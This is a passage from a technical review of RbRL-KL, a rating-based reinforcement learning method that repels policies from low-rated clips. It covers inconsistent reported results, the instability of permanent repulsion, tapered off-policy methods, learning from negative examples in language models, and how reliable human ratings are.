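|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbRL, both versions | 163 | 239 | 205 | 235 |
| With the push, January | 201 | 227 | 183 | 206 |
| With the push, November | 261 | 337 | 297 | 304 |

In the January version of the paper, the graded push scored lower than RbRL in three of the four settings. Wu and colleagues concluded that it had limited value on HalfCheetah and suggested that extra KL terms might hurt performance on such a simple task. In the November version, it scored higher than RbRL in all four settings, by 29% to 60%, although both versions list the same hyperparameters, including the weights on each class.

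There could be an innocent explanation, such as a corrected bug or a better value for some unlisted setting. But RbRL's scores are identical to the second decimal, so Wu and colleagues evidently didn't rerun the baseline with whatever changed, as a fair comparison would require. The Walker and Quadruped scores with the push are also identical, so any correction affected only HalfCheetah.

Wu and colleagues also don't say who or what rated the clips, whereas White and colleagues stated which of their ratings came from people. The pseudocode from Wu's group has people rating the clips, and the group writes that it used the simulator's rewards only to evaluate finished policies. If that is right, a program can't have computed the ratings from those rewards, although one did in the group's other experiments on Walker and Quadruped. But at the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured,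 people would have needed nearly 300 hours to give 1,000 fresh ratings for each of a method's 240 runs. Simulated ratings, or one set shared between runs, seem more likely.

Despite these problems, there is still some evidence for the push. With the January scores for HalfCheetah, RbRL-KL scores higher in 19 of 24 comparisons. Without HalfCheetah and both copies of the duplicated score, it scores higher in 16 of the remaining 18, with a median gain of about 14%. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen about once in 1,500 tries. So if the remaining scores are correct, random seeds alone are unlikely to explain the results. Something in RbRL-KL probably did help, but it may not have been the grading.

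### How strong was the baseline?

Both methods scored below 430 out of 1,000 on Cartpole-balance, which Wu and colleagues call the simplest of the six tasks. The new term may therefore look useful because the method it was added to was badly tuned.

Rose and colleagues, from the same group, worked on tuning RbRL without any push. One RbRL setting is κ, which appears in the formula for the reward model's rating probabilities. Wu and colleagues don't list κ in their table of settings, and a better-tuned reward model might have helped as much as the push did.

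Changing how the reward model learns does help. Wu and colleagues' multi-task method, which uses no push, consistently beat RbRL on these same six tasks. The November results for RbRL-KL don't include a comparison with that method, so they don't show whether the push would still help when the reward is better.

Kharyal and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the loss. Separately from their experiments in which the agent collects ratings as it learns, they trained reward models on fixed sets of simulated ratings for three tasks. R4's loss led to faster learning or a higher final score than RbRL's on all three. They compared R4 with RbRL but not with RbRL-KL, which they don't cite. No independent replication of RbRL-KL seems to have appeared by December 2026.

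### Would an ungraded push work as well?

Unlike RbRL, RbRL-KL pushes the policy away from rated clips, and it pushes harder against the lower classes. Wu and colleagues compared this graded push only with no push at all, so any benefit could come entirely from having a push, rather than from grading it. They published no run with equal weights, reversed weights, or a push away from the worst class only.

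These alternatives could behave very differently. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the "very bad", "bad" and "good" classes had means of -2, -1 and 1, and the policy's mean was 0. In the table, the total weight stays at 1.75, but its split between the classes varies. A positive push moves the policy towards the better behaviour.

| Design | Weights, worst class first | Push on the policy's mean |
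|---|---|---|
| Graded, as in RbRL-KL | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | +2.25 |
| Equal | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | +1.17 |
| Reversed | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Worst class only | 1.75, 0, 0 | +3.50 |

Graded weights beat equal weights here, but using only the worst class produces the strongest push in the right direction. If that held in real training, raters would need to mark only the very bad clips, and finer labels would add nothing to the push. A test of this would need to keep the total weight fixed, because otherwise a design might win only because its push is stronger or weaker overall.

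Another useful control would be to shuffle the ratings used to sort clips into classes for the push, while still training the reward model on the correct ratings. According to the pseudocode, every rated clip comes from the starting policy, so a push away from those clips would encourage the agent to abandon its initial behaviour whatever their ratings. If shuffled ratings worked as well as real ones, the push would be encouraging exploration without drawing on people's judgements.

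Wu and colleagues call for ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, but only to find the best weights. They assume that the weights should decrease from the worst class upwards, and that assumption needs testing. They have already run this kind of test in the multi-task paper, where they replaced their learned weights with equal ones and also trained with each part of the loss alone.

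The conflicting signs in the printed equations add another uncertainty, because without public code the gains can't be credited to repulsion of any kind.

### Using the same ratings twice

One can also object in principle that the push in RbRL-KL contains no new information, because the reward model has already learned from every rated clip. If the reward model fits the ratings well, it predicts low returns for "very bad" behaviour, and ordinary training already makes that behaviour less likely. A push based on the same labels would count the evidence twice. It could also make the policy too cautious about anything resembling a bad clip, and any wrong rating would do damage through both the reward model and the push.

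One reply is that the push can still move the policy away from the behaviour in a clip rated "very bad" when the reward model has scored that clip too highly. This would matter most when the reward model is inaccurate, for instance because it was trained on few ratings.

The results fit that reply to some extent. Within most tasks, the push raised scores more in the settings where RbRL did badly. On Walker, the gains were 14% and 22% in the two settings where RbRL scored lowest, and 3% and 4% in the two where it scored highest. But chance would produce the same pattern, because if RbRL scores low in one setting by bad luck, the gain over it looks large. Wu and colleagues didn't report a better test, which would be to vary the number of ratings and check whether the benefit of the push shrinks as the reward model improves.

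The timing in the pseudocode also weakens the reply. The reward model finishes training before the policy starts to learn, so the push can't be a temporary aid while the reward model improves. It would have to correct errors that last throughout the policy's training. The push's weights also never decrease, so it keeps acting on the policy even where the reward is accurate.

Wu and colleagues also reply that low-rated clips are abundant and RbRL leaves much of their value unused, but learning a reward from those clips is already a substantial use of them. *DenseReward* (2026) describes a model that watches a robot arm and predicts its progress through a task. Removing failed attempts from the training data raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131, an increase of 62%. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the predictions, so it doesn't rule out a further benefit from using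 the failures again to push a policy.

The push could still be useful despite this objection, but it needs a harder test. RbRL-KL should beat a method that uses the same ratings to train the best available reward model, and so far Wu and colleagues have compared it only with RbRL.

### Results from failures without grades

The group's earlier methods treat all failures alike, so they give some evidence about repulsion itself. Wu and Cao tested their discriminator method on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They compared it with plain PPO and with two methods that learn from expert demonstrations, GAIL and POfD. The last column gives the better of the GAIL and POfD results.

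| Task | Plain PPO | PPO with failures | Best method using experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,697 | 1,350 | 377 |
| Hopper | 2,413 | 3,488 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid | 559 | 5,595 | 3,018 |
| Walker2D | 3,123 | 4,944 | 3,366 |
| HumanoidStandup | 125,179 | 94,601 | 93,214 |
| Pendulum | -1,267 | -1,008 | -879 |

The method beat both plain PPO and the methods that had expert help on Humanoid and Walker2D. Plain PPO did better on HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup, although the HalfCheetah scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be luck. On Pendulum, plain TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, had the best result, scoring -177 against -443 for TRPO with failures.

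Wu and Cao explain the weaker results by saying that failures carry little information in simple tasks. That may apply to Pendulum, but HumanoidStandup requires a many-jointed body to get up off the floor, and plain PPO scored 32% higher there. The type of failure may matter more than the difficulty of the task. In Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2D, where the method clearly beat PPO, an episode normally ends when the body falls. The stored failures came from a random policy, which soon falls over, so behaving differently from them largely means staying upright. In HalfCheetah, a random policy mostly thrashes on the spot, and the agent can avoid that without learning which way to run.

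The baselines are also puzzling. Plain TRPO scored 24 or less on the four running and hopping tasks, where plain PPO scored between 559 and 3,123. The two algorithms are closely related, so the gap suggests they had different rewards or settings. Wu and Cao mention dense rewards, which give feedback at every step, when discussing the plain algorithms' success on Pendulum, but they don't specify which rewards each baseline received on the other tasks. If plain PPO had dense rewards throughout, the failure method's losses to PPO would be less damaging and its wins over PPO more impressive.

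In their 2024 work on failures, Wu and colleagues report faster learning on three tasks that reward only success. Their method also used hindsight experience replay, which can speed up learning without pushing the policy away from failures. The result is encouraging for the use of failures, but it doesn't show whether grading them helps.

A newer method from another group learns from both successful and failed episodes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a discriminator to tell the two apart. They use it to reward the agent for visiting states and taking actions typical of success, and for avoiding those typical of failure. Robots fine-tuned this way learned significantly faster than robots rewarded only for finishing the task, in simulation and with real objects.

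Tsao and colleagues also prove that their added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, a guarantee that RbRL-KL's permanent push lacks. Their method succeeded with only two labels, and PMPO also needed only two to gain from repulsion in the robot stacking test.

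## What stops repulsion from ruining the policy?

A push that never fades can keep moving a policy long after the policy has moved away from bad behaviour. In the one-dimensional example, the "very bad", "bad" and "good" clips have means of -2, -1 and 1, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose the "very good" clips have a mean of 2, so training should stop near 2. If the policy's mean is m, the pushes from the other three groups add up to 1.75m + 2.25.

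| Policy's mean | Push on the mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 19.75 |

The push has more than doubled by the time the policy reaches the best behaviour. If each training step moves the mean by a tenth of the push, the mean passes 2 on the sixth step, 10 on the fourteenth and 100 on the twenty-eighth.

The learned reward can stop this only if its pull grows faster with distance than the push does. Suppose the reward pulls the mean back towards 2 with a force of k for each unit of distance. If k is 1.75 or less, the push is always stronger than the pull. If k is 3.5, the mean settles at 5.3, and even if k is 10, it settles at 2.7, well past the best clips. A reward model is unlikely to predict such a steep fall in reward where nobody has rated anything.

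Walker's forces are limited, so its policy can't increase them indefinitely, but it could still drive every joint to a limit. Wu and colleagues report no such collapse with RbRL-KL. Perhaps the reward term was strong enough to prevent it, or training ended early enough. A program that mistakenly pulled the policy towards the stored clips would also have been stable, because the pull would stop once the policy matched them.

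### Why fresh failures are safer than stored ones

Ordinary reinforcement learning routinely pushes policies away from bad behaviour, usually without ruining them. Le Roux and colleagues explain that with on-policy data, a run that has become improbable is rarely sampled again, so training rarely penalises it.

A policy that chooses from a list of actions usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. Penalising an action that has probability π lowers its score in proportion to 1 - π. If the training data comes from the current policy's own actions, that action appears in a fraction π of the data, so the average reduction is proportional to π(1 - π). If the action instead makes up half of a fixed dataset, the average reduction is proportional to 0.5(1 - π).

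| Current probability of the bad action | Average push, stored data | Average push, fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |

As the policy learns to avoid a low-rated action, the push away from that action gets stronger if the data is stored but almost disappears if the data is fresh. Human-rated clips have the same effect as stored data, because the clip of Walker's worst fall stays in the buffer however well Walker now walks.

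### What the policy gradient does with stored data

Le Roux and colleagues prove that running the ordinary policy gradient on stored data amounts to minimising a loss with separate terms for attraction, repulsion and the baseline:

$$L=C+R^{+}D_{KL}(\mu^{+}\|\,\pi)-R^{-}D_{KL}(\mu^{-}\|\,\pi)-c\,D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the data, c is the baseline and C is a constant. R<sup>+</sup> is the total positive reward in the data, averaged over all runs, and μ<sup>+</sup> is the distribution of the rewarded runs, weighted by their rewards. R<sup>-</sup> and μ<sup>-</sup> are defined the same way for the penalised runs. The second term attracts the policy to rewarded behaviour, and the third repels it from penalised behaviour.

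The repulsion is already stronger for lower-rated clips. If the data contain four clips in equal numbers, with rewards of -2, -1, 1 and 2, the distribution μ<sup>-</sup> puts two-thirds of its weight on the worst clip and one-third on the second worst. A program that scored the stored clips and ran the policy gradient on them would push hardest against the worst behaviour without needing the separate weights that Wu and colleagues chose by hand.

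Through the last term, a negative baseline attracts the policy to everything in the dataset, and a positive one repels it from everything. In the four-clip example, a baseline of -2 makes the clips' weights 0, 1, 3 and 4. No clip then repels the policy, so training is stable, but the policy now imitates even the second-worst clip. Le Roux and colleagues object that a baseline low enough to guarantee stability discards what the policy could learn from negative examples.

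### Letting the push fade

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) weights each negative sample by its current probability divided by its original probability, with a cap of 1. If training has cut a bad answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the weight is 0.1. If the probability has risen to 0.02, the weight stays at 1. Good samples always have a weight of 1, so a good run that has accidentally become improbable can recover. Standard importance weights would shrink for that run too, weakening the updates that could make it probable again.

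For the bad action in the table above, this taper makes the average push from stored data equal to the push from fresh data. It also limits the repulsion in the one-dimensional example. Suppose each class contains a single clip at its mean, and the clips came from a policy with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Policy's mean | Push without the taper | Push with the taper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
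| 1 | 4.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 19.75 | Practically 0 |

At a mean of 2, nearly all of the remaining push comes from the "good" clip, because the policy is now very unlikely to produce the other two. Even a modest reward could hold the policy at that mean.

Le Roux and colleagues prove that their objective has an upper limit if the weight on negative samples can shrink to zero. If the weight has any floor above zero, the objective is unbounded. So weakening a permanent repulsion, say by cutting all of RbRL-KL's weights to a tenth, would only delay the problem.

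To use the taper, RbRL-KL would have to be redesigned to store each clip's original probability and push against individual clips instead of a class's Gaussian. The taper might also fade too soon on long clips, because small drops in each step's probability multiply into a tiny weight for the whole clip. This is less of a worry because Le Roux and colleagues applied the taper to whole answers of up to 512 tokens, and the bad answers still helped.

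### How TOPR performed

They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on mathematics. For GSM8K, a set of school problems, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 questions. For MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it wrote 32 answers to each of 7,500. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong ones received -1. Training went through the stored answers once, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

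On GSM8K, the untapered method improved at first, then collapsed until nearly all its outputs were unusable. PPO made little progress because its clipping removes the incentive to push a bad answer's probability below 80% of its original value. DPO did better than PPO but much worse than TOPR.

Training on the correct answers alone was stable but led to substantially lower GSM8K scores than TOPR. The difference came mainly from questions the model seldom got right. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the model's single-try accuracy.

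Another test separates the value of bad examples from the value of the taper's cap. With the default settings, ordinary importance weights, which have no cap, worked as well as TOPR. Le Roux and colleagues then used data in which 60% of the answers were wrong and loosened a separate limit on the size of each update. Under those conditions, TOPR still improved the original model, but ordinary importance weights made it worse. After training with them, 31% of the model's answers contained bad reasoning, compared with 12% before training.

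They also varied the balance between good and bad examples, using 50,000 answers of which either 10% or 50% were correct. By changing the baseline, they could change how much the correct answers counted. If p is the share of correct answers and c the baseline, the correct answers' share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

Accuracy on both datasets peaked when this effective share was between 10% and 20%, and fell markedly once the share rose above 50%. When half the answers are correct, an effective share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7, which gives each correct answer a weight of 0.3 and each wrong one -1.7.

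Using more real bad examples worked slightly better than using a baseline to give bad examples more weight. In a later test on GSM8K, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, kept one correct answer, and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised accuracy to 79.6%, from 75.4% with ordinary sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce and each one mattered. Good examples are even scarcer in Walker's early training.

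### Favouring good examples instead

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite balance. They use no importance weights and control the effect of bad samples only through the baseline, V. Their intuition is that a policy learns little from another policy's failures, because it might never have made those mistakes itself.

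They prove where training ends up for a policy that can set the probability of each option freely. If V is below the average reward in the data, V<sup>μ</sup>, then option y ends with the probability

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau,\;0\big)}{V^{\mu}-V}$$

where τ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy therefore settles down even though some options still repel it. Their scores keep falling for ever, but their probabilities are already practically zero, so nothing else changes. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the scores, so the endless fall of one score can damage the others.

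When V reaches the average reward, the limit changes suddenly and the policy usually puts all its probability on a single option, which may not be the best one. If Walker's early data contain 90 "very bad" clips, 6 "bad", 3 "good" and 1 "very good", with ratings from 0 to 3, and each class counts as one option, the average rating is 0.15.

| Baseline | "Very bad" | "Bad" | "Good" | "Very good" | Average rating |
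|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 78% | 10% | 8% | 3% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 47% | 53% | 0% | 1.53 |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

Comparing baselines after only one round of training would favour the wrong one. The highest baseline gives the best average after that round, but the resulting policy can never produce "very good" behaviour again. With a baseline of 0, the average starts lower, but the share of "very good" behaviour rises from 20% after the first round to 33% after the second and 47% after the third, if each round uses data from the previous policy.

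Arnal and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options, then tested it on language models. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MATH, with eight answers per problem and rewards of 1 and -1. An older copy of the model, replaced every 250 steps, generated the answers. On Llama 8B, all seven runs with the baseline set to the average reward eventually collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable.

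Lowering the baseline this way changes the weights only slightly. When half the answers to a problem are correct, the correct ones get a weight of 1.1 and the wrong ones -0.9, so wrong answers still repel the policy strongly. As Cao and colleagues and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* point out, lowering the baseline is the same as adding a little plain imitation of every stored answer, good or bad. The theoretical zero point, β ln Z, is above the average reward rather than below it, but it belongs to an objective that already penalises moving away from the reference policy.

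Asymmetric REINFORCE had mixed results in an independent comparison. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tests it on outdated data against GRPO, a popular relative of PPO that uses the average score of a group of answers as its baseline. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 over seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH but between 1 and 4.5 points lower on three sets of competition problems.

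Later papers don't agree on which way to shift the baseline. The original paper sets the baseline to the average reward plus a shift, and recommends a shift of about -0.1, which favours good examples. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, print the formula with a positive shift and list the method among those that favour learning from failures. If they also ran it with a positive shift, their finding that its gains are fragile agrees with the original paper, where raising the baseline to the average or above caused the collapse.

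### How both findings can hold

The two recommendations are easier to compare by effective share, which is the fraction of the total weight that goes to good examples. A baseline equal to the average reward sets this at 50%, whatever the share of good examples in the data. Arnal and colleagues recommend slightly more than 50%, and TOPR did best at 10–20%.

The taper accounts for much of this gap. Suppose 10% of the answers are correct. In TOPR, the correct answers start with an effective share of 10%. Once the wrong answers become a tenth as probable, their weights also fall to a tenth, and the correct answers' share rises to 53%. TOPR therefore learns mostly from failures at first and shifts towards successes as failures become rare. Without the taper, the share would stay at 10% and the push away from wrong answers would not weaken. Asymmetric REINFORCE has no taper, so it needs a safe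 balance from the start.

Setting the baseline below the overall average reward isn't enough to prevent collapse either. In the GSM8K data, only about a third of the answers were wrong, so the average reward was about 0.33. The untapered method still collapsed with a baseline of 0. A likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty. On a problem where the model got only 2 of 16 answers right, the average reward would be -0.75, so a baseline of 0 would be far too high. Arnal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each problem's average. A single zero point for all of Walker's clips could fail in the same way if some starting positions are much harder than others.

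Equal weights don't guarantee balance either when the data comes from older copies of the model. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss multiplies each weight by the answer's current log-probability. If good and bad answers have drifted to very different log-probabilities, their contributions no longer cancel, and training can become unstable.

### Where the freed probability goes

Even a limited push away from one option shifts probability to others, and the loss doesn't specify which ones. Suppose a softmax policy chooses among three options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training penalises the third. One gradient step of size 1 changes the scores by 0.6, 0.3 and -0.9. The first two scores rise in proportion to how probable those options already were.

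| | First option | Second option | Penalised option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| After three steps at full strength | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| After three steps with TOPR's taper | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.013 |

The second option loses probability although nobody criticised it. After three full steps, it has lost 0.19, nearly twice the penalised option's starting probability. If the second option was the right one, the policy is now much less likely to choose it.

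For small steps, an option other than the penalised one gains probability exactly when its current probability is above a threshold, which is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities minus the penalised option's probability. In the example, the threshold is 0.36, so the first option gains and the second loses. If training penalises the first option instead, the threshold is -0.14 and both of the others gain. A full step then gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

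Penalising a common mistake spreads probability across the other outputs, while penalising a rare one tends to concentrate it on the outputs that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the "squeezing effect". They prove that in simple softmax models the penalised output always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The rest tend to lose more when the penalised output was already improbable.

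Their work explains why training a language model with DPO for a long time on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers often makes both kinds of answer less probable. The answers need not come from the model being trained, so the rejected ones are often ones it would hardly ever write. Penalising them moves probability to the model's most probable output, which may be neither the preferred nor the rejected answer and may consist of repeated phrases.

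DPO weakens its updates once the model separates a pair of answers well, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that this is often not enough for "easy negatives", bad answers that the model already recognises as bad. In a graded scheme, the "very bad" clips have the largest weight, and they soon become easy negatives for any policy that improves.

Walker's policy outputs continuous actions rather than choosing from a list. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, penalising a clip moves the mean directly away from it, whether or not anything better lies in that direction. The change is larger the further the clip is from the mean, so the most improbable failures again have the strongest effect.

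### When punishing mistakes is enough

Language models can still learn surprisingly well from their mistakes alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each MATH problem. One version learned only from the correct answers and another only from the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved at least once in the given number of tries.

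| Training | 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with a tenth of the weight on each correct answer | 76.6 | 96.7 |

With a single try at each problem, the model trained by penalising mistakes was nearly as accurate as the one trained with PPO, and it kept the full range of solutions that the original model could find. Rewarding successes narrowed that range. The model learned to repeat the solutions it had already found, and it could no longer solve some problems that the original model solved occasionally.

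The last row fits TOPR's results. If 70% of the answers are correct and each gets a tenth of the weight of an incorrect one, correct answers have an effective share of about 19%, just inside the range that worked best in TOPR.

Zhu and colleagues explain their success with the same formula that produces the squeezing effect. Penalising a wrong answer raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. They regard this as an advantage because it preserves what the model already knows. Two features of their experiment make this view reasonable. The wrong answers were ones the model had just produced itself, so they were often fairly probable, and the penalty stopped once the model stopped producing them. The model also solved 63% of the problems before training, so the probability removed from wrong answers often went to right ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend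 their method for models that start out strong.

An untrained Walker has neither advantage. Pushing it away from one kind of fall mostly makes other kinds of fall more probable, so it won't learn to walk this way. Repulsion might still help later in training, when Walker usually stays upright and the remaining failures come from its own recent behaviour.

### Changing the balance during training

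Decugis and colleagues tested how long such gains last. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weights on successes and failures separately. Too much weight on successes made the models' answers less varied, as Zhu and colleagues had found. Too much weight on failures raised accuracy quickly, but performance later declined and the range of correct answers shrank.

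They traced this decline to how different failures combine. Because programs can fail in many ways, wrong ones vary more than correct ones. When training pushes against all the wrong programs at once, the effects specific to each mostly cancel out, leaving only what the programs have in common, such as text that isn't code. In the smaller model, up to 90% of the change from training was in the final layer, nearly all of it along a single direction. Walker's falls vary in the same way, so averaging a whole class of them into one Gaussian could lose even more of the information specific to each fall.

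Decugis and colleagues recommend favouring successes only while the model solves few problems, weighting successes and failures roughly equally while it explores, and pushing harder against failures late in training. Their method, FADE, adjusts the weights automatically. With FADE, the smaller model reached its best accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed weights, and the larger one 2,000 steps sooner. RbRL-KL uses fixed weights, so its repulsion is already at full strength early in training, when successes are rarest.

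Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, also find that the best balance changes, in a way that depends on the algorithm. They check whether each update at earlier points in training makes the finished model's answers more or less probable. When a model learns only from bad examples, its updates consistently make those answers more probable. In PPO and GRPO, updates from good examples make them more probable, while updates from bad examples make them less probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bad examples keep the model exploring instead of settling too early.

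In DPO, the bad examples mostly restrain the model early in training and later help shape its answers to unfamiliar questions. Removing them from the early stage made the final model worse, so they are useful there even if they appear to work against the final result. Versions of DPO, PPO and GRPO that varied the strength of the push away from bad examples scored higher than the standard versions in every comparison, with three runs each. For PPO and GRPO, however, the best change was sometimes a weaker push and sometimes a stronger one, so there is no simple rule for setting its strength.

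It is also an open question which failures the policy should be pushed away from most strongly. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a language model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Its own method trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. If the same holds for Walker, a competent policy would learn more from a clip of a slightly clumsy walk than from a clip of an immediate collapse, but RbRL-KL gives the collapse four times the weight.

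## Can human ratings bear this use?

RbRL-KL's weights make sense only if the rater has put each clip in the right class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people interpret and evaluate a task differently, which may make individual ratings less reliable. They did not test how wrong or inconsistent ratings affect RbRL-KL.

### How consistent are raters?

People seem to agree more when they compare things than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each set of 50. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared the paintings in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still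 higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers.

Comparisons are noisy too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who judged the same pairs of language-model answers twice, three days apart, preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when their first judgement was that one answer was "much better", and 58.6% when it was "slightly better".

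Some ratings are fairly stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the average change was a third of a point or less. But as an agent improves, people have less reason to change their standards for similarity than for quality.

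A rater can be consistent and still be stricter than another rater. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two people who reviewed the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined and took about half of the work, that alone would have lowered the average score by about 0.4. The raw scores levelled off, but after correcting for who was reviewing, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. In RbRL-KL, a strict rater who calls a "good" clip "bad" raises its class weight from 0.25 to 0.5.

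Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trains policies directly on comparisons and shows that mistakes between nearly equal outcomes do little harm. If raters also get clear cases wrong, so that a quarter of all labels are reversed at random, the average update shrinks by half. In Yu's experiments, training collapsed with random reversals at that rate but was barely affected when the same number of errors fell on nearly equal outcomes. For ratings, confusing "good" with "very good" should likewise matter much less than confusing "very good" with "very bad".

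### When an excellent clip gets the worst label

Suppose raters mislabel 10% of excellent clips as "very bad", perhaps because they misunderstood the task or pressed the wrong key. In the one-dimensional example, "very bad" clips have a mean of -2 and excellent clips have a mean of 2. With correct labels, the "very bad" class pushes a policy with a mean of 1 towards better behaviour with a force of 3. The table shows how the errors change that push, assuming raters label every truly "very bad" clip correctly.

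| Truly "very bad" clips | Excellent clips | Share of "very bad" labels that are wrong | Class average | Push on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 | 0.1% | -2.00 | +3.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 9% | -1.64 | +2.64 |
| 100 | 900 | 47% | -0.11 | +1.11 |
| 10 | 900 | 90% | +1.60 | -0.60 |

Early in training there are few excellent clips to mislabel, so the errors barely matter. If excellent clips later outnumber "very bad" ones by 90 to 1, most of the clips labelled "very bad" are actually excellent, and the loss pushes the policy away from them most strongly. The 810 correctly labelled excellent clips can't offset the 90 errors, because RbRL-KL leaves the top class out of the push.

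In a reward model, the correct labels do count. Take the class boundaries from the earlier RbRL example, 0.25, 0.56 and 0.89, with κ at 30. The midpoint of the "very good" class is 0.945 and that of the "very bad" class is 0.125. If the model gives all excellent clips the same predicted return, training moves that return until the model's average predicted midpoint equals the average midpoint of the labels:

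$$0.9\times0.945+0.1\times0.125=0.863$$

This happens at a return of about 0.93, which is still in the "very good" range. With the boundaries fixed, raters would have to mislabel more than about 27% of excellent clips for those clips to fall below correctly labelled "good" ones. So the reward model is much safer than the push for this kind of error.

A large network could memorise the mislabelled clips instead of averaging over similar ones, and would then predict low rewards for some excellent behaviour. RbRL-KL is exposed to both problems because it uses the same labels to train the reward model and to push the policy away from low-rated behaviour. Labelling a "very bad" clip "very good" does less damage to the push, because the clip drops out of it, but the error still affects the reward model.

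### Old labels and new standards

Raters may call Walker's first few steps "good" because it had only fallen before, then call the same steps "bad" once it can walk much further. RbRL-KL would keep pushing the policy away from the stored clip with a weight of 0.25, although a new rating would raise the weight to 0.5. It would never push the policy away from an early clip rated "very good", however poor that clip looked later.

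Some evidence suggests that people use earlier behaviour as a baseline for their ratings. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants rated the first robot they saw 3.86 on average and the second 3.35. The ratings varied widely, so this evidence is weak, but it agrees with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on what the learner did before.

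A rating can also depend on what the rater believes the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a driver who never slips, but worse for one who might. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

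Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge behaviour by what the agent will be able to do after training. Assuming the agent will be perfect can be as harmful as assuming it will be incompetent. In their theoretical model, an error of size δ in a person's estimate of one action's value can reduce the trained policy's return by up to δ/(1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an error of 1 could reduce the return by up to 100 if the policy keeps returning to the state where the person misjudged the action.

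Changes in a rater's standards can harm a reward model at least as much as they harm the push. Suppose an early stagger gets "very good" and a much better walk gets "good" a month later. A reward model fitted to both labels will score staggering above walking. The push fails in a related way, because it drives the policy away from the walk but not from the stagger. New ratings would fix both problems only if the program also removed the old labels or gave them less weight.

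### Uneven classes

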